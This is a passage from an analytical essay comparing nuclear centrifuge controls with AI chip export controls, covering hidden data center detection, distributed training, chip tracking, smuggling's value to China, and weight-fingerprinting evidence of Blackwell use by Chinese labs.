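Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85 percent aren't necessarily hidden. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news story or database. Sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Clymer's program began to fail at a tenth of that size, but it only had to recognize a data center in an image, while Epoch AI has to learn that the site exists and confirm what it is.

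Deliberate hiding makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site with 100,000 H100e could complete a training run of 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about the size of Grok 4's. One hidden site would probably be too small to train a leading 2026 model, but it could train one close behind.

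This margin will shrink. By 2028, matching a leading model of spring 2026 may take only about 18,000 H100e. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the Omaha site, those would draw about 8 megawatts, less than the data centers that satellites have a good record of detecting.

### Whose chips are inside, and what they run

Finding a data center leaves most of the important questions about it unanswered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images cannot show the chips and are poorly suited to finding sites from scratch, but are good for following construction. In April 2025, for example, the builder of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month show parts of the site without foundations. The steel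 was only nearing completion in August.

Images give only a rough idea of capacity. Epoch AI's method, applied to the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Aerial photographs gave a clearer answer about the number of gas turbines at the site. In April 2025 they showed 35, while xAI had sought permits for only 15. The company began removing turbines after the public complained.

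Heat can show whether a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes thermal images that distinguish active cooling equipment and transformers from idle ones. However, a hot chiller looks much the same whether the computers are mining cryptocurrency, as they were at this site, or doing other work, such as training an AI model.

Even finding out which data centers are used for AI is difficult. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compiled a list of 9,946 data centers from almost 15,000 web pages, but found enough evidence to classify only 181 as built or optimized for AI. It left the rest unresolved, because a site with no public evidence of AI use may still have AI chips.

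Sales records give a better idea of ownership. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is more than enough for a leading training run, but the missing chips are probably spread among many owners.

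An owner may also rent its chips to someone else. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show which company uses it or how much of it that company uses. Satellites mainly help find the building. A complete answer also requires identifying the chips, who controls them and what they are running.

An enrichment plant requires much less follow-up than a data center. Only a few countries have enrichment plants, and a state with a safeguards agreement must declare any it has to the IAEA. If investigators find centrifuges enriching uranium at an undeclared site in such a state, they have found a violation, whatever the state says the uranium is for.

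No comparable rule covers data centers, and there are far more of them. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and thought this was probably an undercount. If one of a thousand sites were illegal, a satellite search that found them all would still leave investigators with a thousand candidates. Secrecy would not distinguish the illegal site either, because legal projects often operate under obscure holding companies for as long as possible, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Meta, for instance, used the name Wildcat LLC.

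Inspectors with access could settle many of these questions. They could count the chips and check their serial numbers, but it would be harder to find out what the chips had been used for. A centrifuge plant can retain traces of highly enriched uranium, while a chip holds no lasting record of an old training run unless someone has arranged for one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to create such a record. Chips could keep secure logs, or separate devices could monitor the chips' power use or the data passing between them. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Baker and colleagues think these methods could work, but that states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

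For sites that a state hasn't declared, they rely more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, and use satellite images as a supplement. This matches the history of centrifuge plants. These methods should work better against a large AI program than against a plant that needs only a few dozen people, because more people would know about the program. However, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, since that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

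### Splitting a program among several sites

A state can divide its centrifuges among several plants with almost no loss of output, because the plants do not need to exchange anything while they run. Splitting makes it more likely that someone finds at least one plant but less likely that they find all of them. If a state has three plants, each with an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, but the chance that all three are found is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. The first discovery would prove a violation, but the remaining plants could keep enriching uranium.

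AI training is harder to split across sites because the chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. But in distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model separately for a while, then combine its changes with those of the other sites. This greatly reduces the data they have to exchange.

Large developers already train across several data centers. Google used more than one for its first Gemini Ultra model, connected by a fast private network. Slower connections are now less of an obstacle. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across distant data centers with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. DeepMind's experiments used models with billions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The experiments are good evidence that splitting training between sites works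 on a small scale, but they don't show what it would cost for a leading model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect distributed training to work at large scale too. Their example is a run on 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centers. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would probably be too small to stand out. They argue that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to split the run this way, even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent, a figure they use only as an illustration.

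Under the same assumptions, a leading run of 2026 that would take 160,000 H100s at one site would take 208,000 across 42 sites if splitting raises the number of chips by 30 percent. The sites would draw about 250 megawatts in total. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of discovery, investigators have a 57 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would remove only about 2 percent of the chips, and that site would look much like any other small data center.

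The sites would not be fully independent, though, because they would have to exchange data and would probably share suppliers and some staff. One informant could therefore expose many of them. Running 42 sites also takes more people than running three centrifuge plants. A state could split a leading AI program only at considerable cost and with many people knowing about it, but a program on the scale of Kimi K3's would already fit in one or two small sites.

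### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips. They argue that distributed training makes small clusters important, and that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Searching for data centers would also be too broad. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centers hold classified government systems that no state would want foreigners to inspect.

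The strongest argument for recording chips at the factory is that very few companies can make advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that could record every chip as it left the factory would not have to search thousands of buildings for it later.

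Tracking also works for small numbers of chips. A cluster of 100 chips is nearly invisible from above, but each chip can still have a serial number and a recorded owner. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to remain useful for longer than searching for hidden sites.

Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to check that they stay there. A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the response time limits how far away it can be. Location reports would reveal less about the owner's work than a physical inspection. But Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough to resist tampering by a capable state. They estimate that developing a secure processor to add to existing chips would take one to three years, and that designing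 more secure chips and getting them into wide use would take two to five years.

The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Tracking new production won't find the roughly one million chips with no known owner, or the several hundred thousand that smugglers have probably taken to China. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, inspections and whistleblowers. Their plan depends on the United States and China both wanting the search to succeed. Without China's help, American officials could track exports but not the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

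Tracking would also miss other kinds of hardware. If developers learned to train powerful models on ordinary gaming chips, governments would have to monitor equipment in millions of homes. Scher and Thiergart think informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large-scale attempt to collect gaming chips, but they worry about what monitoring would do to privacy. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, with priority given to chips.

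The IAEA has tried a similar approach with centrifuges by monitoring the workshops that make them. This worked until Iran shut the inspectors out in 2021.

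## What a partial leak is worth

A partial leak of centrifuges is worth something, because a state with too few can still reach a bomb later and can learn to build more. Extra chips save their owner time, but each addition saves less than the one before, so their value isn't proportional to their number. By a simple calculation, all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 put the country's computing power about three to five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. People who compare the two kinds of control often miss this and treat a nuclear leak as all-or-nothing and a chip leak as proportional.

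### Fewer centrifuges and a later bomb

The deterrent value of enriched uranium jumps when a state has enough for its first weapon, because material for nine tenths of a bomb deters nobody. But that jump depends on how much material the state has, and centrifuges keep producing material for years. At Iran Watch's ratings, one cascade of 174 IR-6s does about 1,150 SWU a year, which is enough to produce material for a first weapon from natural uranium in 3.4 years. A second cascade cuts the wait to 1.7 years, saving 20 months, and a third cuts it to 1.1 years, saving only seven more.

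The value of a cascade also depends on what its owner already has. If the state has uranium enriched to 60 percent, a single cascade needs 36 days instead of 3.4 years.

An incomplete delivery can be useless. Libya had thousands of casings but no rotors, so it could not assemble any of the P-2s it had ordered. A government can therefore stop the whole plant by blocking the rotors alone, whereas blocking half of the finished machines would only delay it.

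### Copying centrifuges

A country that obtains centrifuges can also learn from them, and for Iran this mattered far more than the uranium they could enrich. The 500 used machines that Khan's network sent to Iran could have enriched enough uranium for at most a quarter of a bomb a year, but Iran went on to install almost 22,000 of its own.

Some states may not even need a sample. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help and without any material that export controls could cover. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that centrifuge technology was a real barrier in the 1950s, when it required the best tools available, and that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary industry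 improved over that time, while the basic machine stayed the same.

Kemp's main evidence is historical. He studied about 20 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Australia's program had only three to six researchers in its first three years.

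Kemp also cites secret American and British government studies that reached similar conclusions decades ago. In one, an American nuclear contractor judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Officials at the time still expected such a plant to pose complex technical problems.

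Since small plants are also very hard to detect, Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about technology and more about why states want bombs. Some feel threatened, and he would try to reduce the threat. Others want status, and he would try to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges by themselves, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

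Albright, Stricker and Wood interpreted the history very differently in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (2013), a year before Kemp's article. They count roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and find that almost all "depended importantly on foreign supplies" and almost all benefited from another country's classified information. *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016), from the nonproliferation research center CNS, likewise argues that illegal purchases were crucial to Iran and North Korea, and that the next country to seek a bomb will undoubtedly make them too.

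The two sides are largely counting different states. Kemp's list includes industrial countries that mastered the centrifuge and stopped there, while Albright and his co-authors look at countries that wanted weapons, many of them poorer and in a hurry. The fact that these countries bought abroad shows that buying was easier, but it doesn't show that they had no other way. But Sweden's success is also weak evidence of what Libya could have done.

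Albright and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Kemp, but their premise is close to his. They expect developing countries to acquire better machine tools and manufacturing skills, and they see this as a reason to strengthen controls, because those countries could become suppliers to smugglers. Their more than 100 recommendations include watch lists of key goods that would let governments spot a suspicious combination of orders.

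Kemp would keep some controls. He accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that restrictions on technology can make such weaknesses worse. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, responds largely favorably to Kemp in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He adds that a state without foreign suppliers has to spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes. Controls can also keep it from building high-performance machines, which matters because one of Urenco's TC-21s does as much enrichment as about 125 IR-1s.

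Iran's history fits neither side's argument well. Even with foreign drawings and machines, Iran took 19 years to reach its first test of a full cascade. This help evidently did not make the work quick, and a machine that took so long to copy cannot have been very easy for Iran to build. Khan saved Iran time on something it could have done alone if Kemp is right, or made it possible if Albright and his co-authors are right. It is hard to settle this from one country, but Kemp's case is stronger for states with a good engineering industry than for the isolated or poorer states that have most often wanted a bomb.

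### Chips do not make more chips

A smuggled accelerator is useful as soon as someone plugs in the server, while a smuggled centrifuge may be missing its rotor and has to be connected to others in a cascade. But owning an accelerator does very little to help a state make another, because the difficulty lies in the factories, and an engineer can't get their equipment by taking an H100 apart.

Smuggled chips also lose value faster than centrifuges. A centrifuge that still runs after ten years does as much toward a bomb as when it was new. In 8-bit arithmetic, a leading training run took about 160,000 H100s in spring 2026 and would take 800,000 a year later if growth continued at its usual rate. Over that year, a smuggled fleet of 100,000 H100s would fall from 63 percent of the chips needed for a leading run to 13 percent.

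Models can be copied, so once a company has trained one on smuggled chips and published the weights, anyone can download them, including states that never smuggled any chips. A leak of chips to one developer can therefore benefit many other countries, which a delivery of centrifuges doesn't do by itself.

### How much time smuggled chips buy

Suppose that the leader's computing power grows by the same factor every year, and that a follower's grows equally fast from a lower level. The follower has today what the leader had some time ago, and that time is

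lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

where the compute ratio is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. The formula also gives the value of a leak, if the ratio compares a country's computing power with the smuggled chips and without them.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, so smuggling multiplied that power by 1.5. At fivefold growth a year, the long-run rate for frontier training compute, that increase equals ln(1.5) / ln(5), or 0.25 years of growth. At 2.6-fold growth, the rate at which the world's total AI arithmetic grew in one recent year, it equals 0.42 years. The table also gives results for both ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, holding China's other computing power at about 1.32 million H100e.

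| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Multiplied the rest by | Time gained at 5-fold growth | At 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.2 | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.5 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.2 | 6 months | 10 months |

Slower growth at the frontier makes a leak more valuable, since the same extra chips are then worth more months of progress. Because the time gained depends on the logarithm of computing power, it rises more slowly than the number of chips. The top row's total is less than a fifth of the bottom row's, but the time gained is a quarter as long. At fivefold annual growth, doubling computing power gains any owner 5.2 months, whether it goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000 or from one million to two million.

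The example's least realistic assumption is that all of China's chips form one pool. Chinese companies compete with one another and do not share their clusters, so who buys a shipment can matter more than its size. Another 10,000 H100s would advance the country's total by one or two days, but if they all went to a company that already had 10,000, they would advance that company's total by five to nine months.

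The calculation also ignores progress in training methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the follower adopts every improvement immediately, the follower has better methods than the leader had at the same level of computing power. The relevant growth rates are then about 15-fold and 8-fold a year, and the smuggled third is worth only about two months.

Real developers do not have equal methods, so the formula's error can be very large. The leading models of spring 2026 took roughly 42 times the estimated compute of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At fivefold annual growth, the formula puts K3 2.3 years behind, or 1.4 years with the allowance for better methods. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, according to the benchmark measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), so the formula's estimates are five to nine times too long. Both compute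 figures are uncertain, but neither is likely to be wrong by enough to explain the difference.

Moonshot may have used its chips more efficiently than the leaders did, and it may also have learned from their models. In July 2026 a White House official accused it of distilling those models, which means training its own model on their output. The official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

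H100-equivalents overstate how well Huawei's chips train models, so smuggled chips, which were a third of China's computing power on paper, were probably more than a third of its training capacity. But the total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the low estimate for rented computing, 670,000 H100e, reduces the value of smuggling to two to four months, and adding the high estimate, 9 million, reduces it to two to three and a half weeks. Without smuggled chips, some buyers would also have rented more or bought more from Huawei.

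The estimate of three to five months is therefore a reasonable first guess at what smuggling added to China's total computing power, but it is little help in judging how far behind a particular Chinese company is.

### A few thousand Blackwells

DeepSeek may have gained much more from smuggling than its share of the chips would suggest. In late 2025, the news site The Information reported, citing six unnamed people, that DeepSeek had illegally obtained several thousand Blackwell chips through shell companies and fake data centers in Southeast Asia, and was using them to develop its next model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* quotes Nvidia as saying that it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and received no tips about them. Nvidia added that such smuggling seemed "far-fetched", but that it pursued any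 tip it received. Its response addressed the fake data centers, but not whether DeepSeek had the chips.

Technical evidence appeared a year later, in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs released *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of the published weights of Chinese models. A developer starts a training run by filling the model with random numbers, which depend partly on the type of chip that generates them. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. Will DePue, who wrote the report, searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces.

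Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from all four companies matched the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. In a search this large, chance alone would produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation, but the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, and DePue confirmed two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips.

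The report estimates how many chips each run needed if it took two to three months (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). It leaves out the sixth model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be a further-trained version of K3.

| Model | Released | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
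| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The chip counts for DeepSeek's two models add up to between 3,000 and 4,000, which fits the "several thousand" in the earlier story. Three thousand Blackwells equal about 7,500 H100e, or about 1 percent of the estimated smuggling total. The largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, which most governments could afford.

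The match identifies the type of chip that generated the first numbers, and DePue infers that the same type did the training. None of this shows where the chips were, or whether anyone smuggled them or otherwise broke the law. The Information's sources said smugglers preferred servers with eight chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matches the kind of chip in those servers, but V4-Pro and K3 match a kind that Nvidia sells mainly in much larger systems. That makes it more plausible that DeepSeek and Moonshot rented those chips outside China, which American rules generally still allowed at the time.

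DeepSeek's experience with Huawei helps explain why it would go to such trouble. In August 2025, several reports said that DeepSeek had been unable to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend servers, although the Chinese government wanted the company to use domestic chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used the Ascends to run its models. By 2026 domestic chips could handle training, at least for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, in which Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware. But that run took more than 50,000 domestic chips.

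Blackwells were not essential either. A few thousand of them helped four companies, but some of their competitors stayed close with older chips. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, yet Z.ai had the leading open-weight model for cyber skills in October 2026.

Pressure on Nvidia has grown since its first response. In a November 2026 letter, 15 national security and AI policy experts, including a former inspector general of the CIA, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board announced the same day that it would set up a committee, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The letter adds no new evidence about what Nvidia knew.

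### Three months behind

Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of benchmarks, and he compared it with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By December the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

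The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure depends partly on the date. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

Epoch AI's own index gives a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on new problems. The leading labs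 may also have reached these scores earlier with models they didn't release.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls don't keep Amazon from buying chips. A company's methods, aims and choices about what to publish can matter as much as its chips, so the lag of the best Chinese model is a poor measure of how much the controls slow China down.

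Downloaded weights help a state that wants a capable model quickly in much the same way that a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent helps a state that wants a bomb. In both cases most of the work is already done, and the state needs relatively few machines to run the model or finish the enrichment, so controls on machines come late.

The resemblance has limits. A state that obtained some of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would leave Iran with less, whereas copies of a model's weights can be in thousands of places at once. Inspectors also try to account for uranium, but nobody keeps track of who has downloaded a model.

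Uranium at 60 percent is a short, known distance from weapon-grade, and that threshold is fixed. The AI frontier keeps advancing, so a model that is three months behind today will be further behind next year unless someone improves it, and a state that wants to lead may have to start again with a larger training run. Further training can sometimes close part of the gap, as it seems to have done for K3.1 Pro, whose fingerprint shows the same starting values as K3's and which was 64 days behind at release instead of 95. But Moonshot had its own chips and K3's developers, and another state that downloaded K3 might have neither.

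### Do leaks defeat the controls?

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that the American chip controls achieve their aim. The best evidence is that DeepSeek and Moonshot apparently used chips that require a license for export to China, and Moonshot then published a model only two months behind the public frontier. If the controls were meant to keep China from having very capable AI, it is hard to call them a success. Catching most smugglers would not have been enough either, because a training run like K3's needs only about 1 percent of the computing power that probably got through.

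A defender of the controls can reply that a strong model is only part of what a country wants from AI. Training K3 took a few thousand chips, but using such models throughout an economy, running millions of agents or doing enough experiments to lead the field would take far more. Smugglers have not supplied chips on that scale. The controls also forced Chinese developers to pay more and to spend engineering effort on weaker hardware, though that effort may have taught them to train efficiently.

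According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the gap in computing power still constrains China. The figures support this. Even including every smuggled chip, all of China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone. Huawei's output for 2026 has about one twenty-fifth the computing power of Nvidia's. DeepSeek also treated computing power as a bottleneck. It wrote in its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model that it planned to close a gap in the model's knowledge by "scaling up the pre-training compute".

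The obvious objection is that the gap has had less effect than its size would suggest. K3 was about three months behind the leading models despite using perhaps a fortieth of their training compute. Chinese companies can also get computing power that the total doesn't count, mainly by renting it. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop this, but it is too recent to judge. If the rule works, the gap may constrain Chinese developers more than it has so far.

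Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, point out that the Soviet Union obtained Western technology during the Cold War despite export controls and still failed to close the gap. In the late 1960s, for example, the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, but by the time its versions were in production, IBM was already selling the System/370. Copying a computer does not give a country the industry it needs to design the next one. The argument fits AI chips well, because they are even harder to make and are improving quickly.

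It fits AI models less well. The Soviet Union copied hardware that it then struggled to manufacture, whereas Chinese developers use smuggled or rented chips to train their own models, some of which people in other countries now download. China also has large commercial companies, many skilled engineers and a growing chip industry, so it may be able to learn from foreign technology more as Iran did from its 500 centrifuges than as the Soviet Union did from IBM. Huawei's low output suggests that China has not yet done so with chips.

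Much of this disagreement is about what the controls are for. A few thousand leaked chips have been enough to train models close to the frontier, which is a failure if the goal is to deny China a particular ability. If the goal is for the United States to have much more AI than China, it matters more that several hundred thousand leaked chips have still left China far short of the computing power of the leading American companies.
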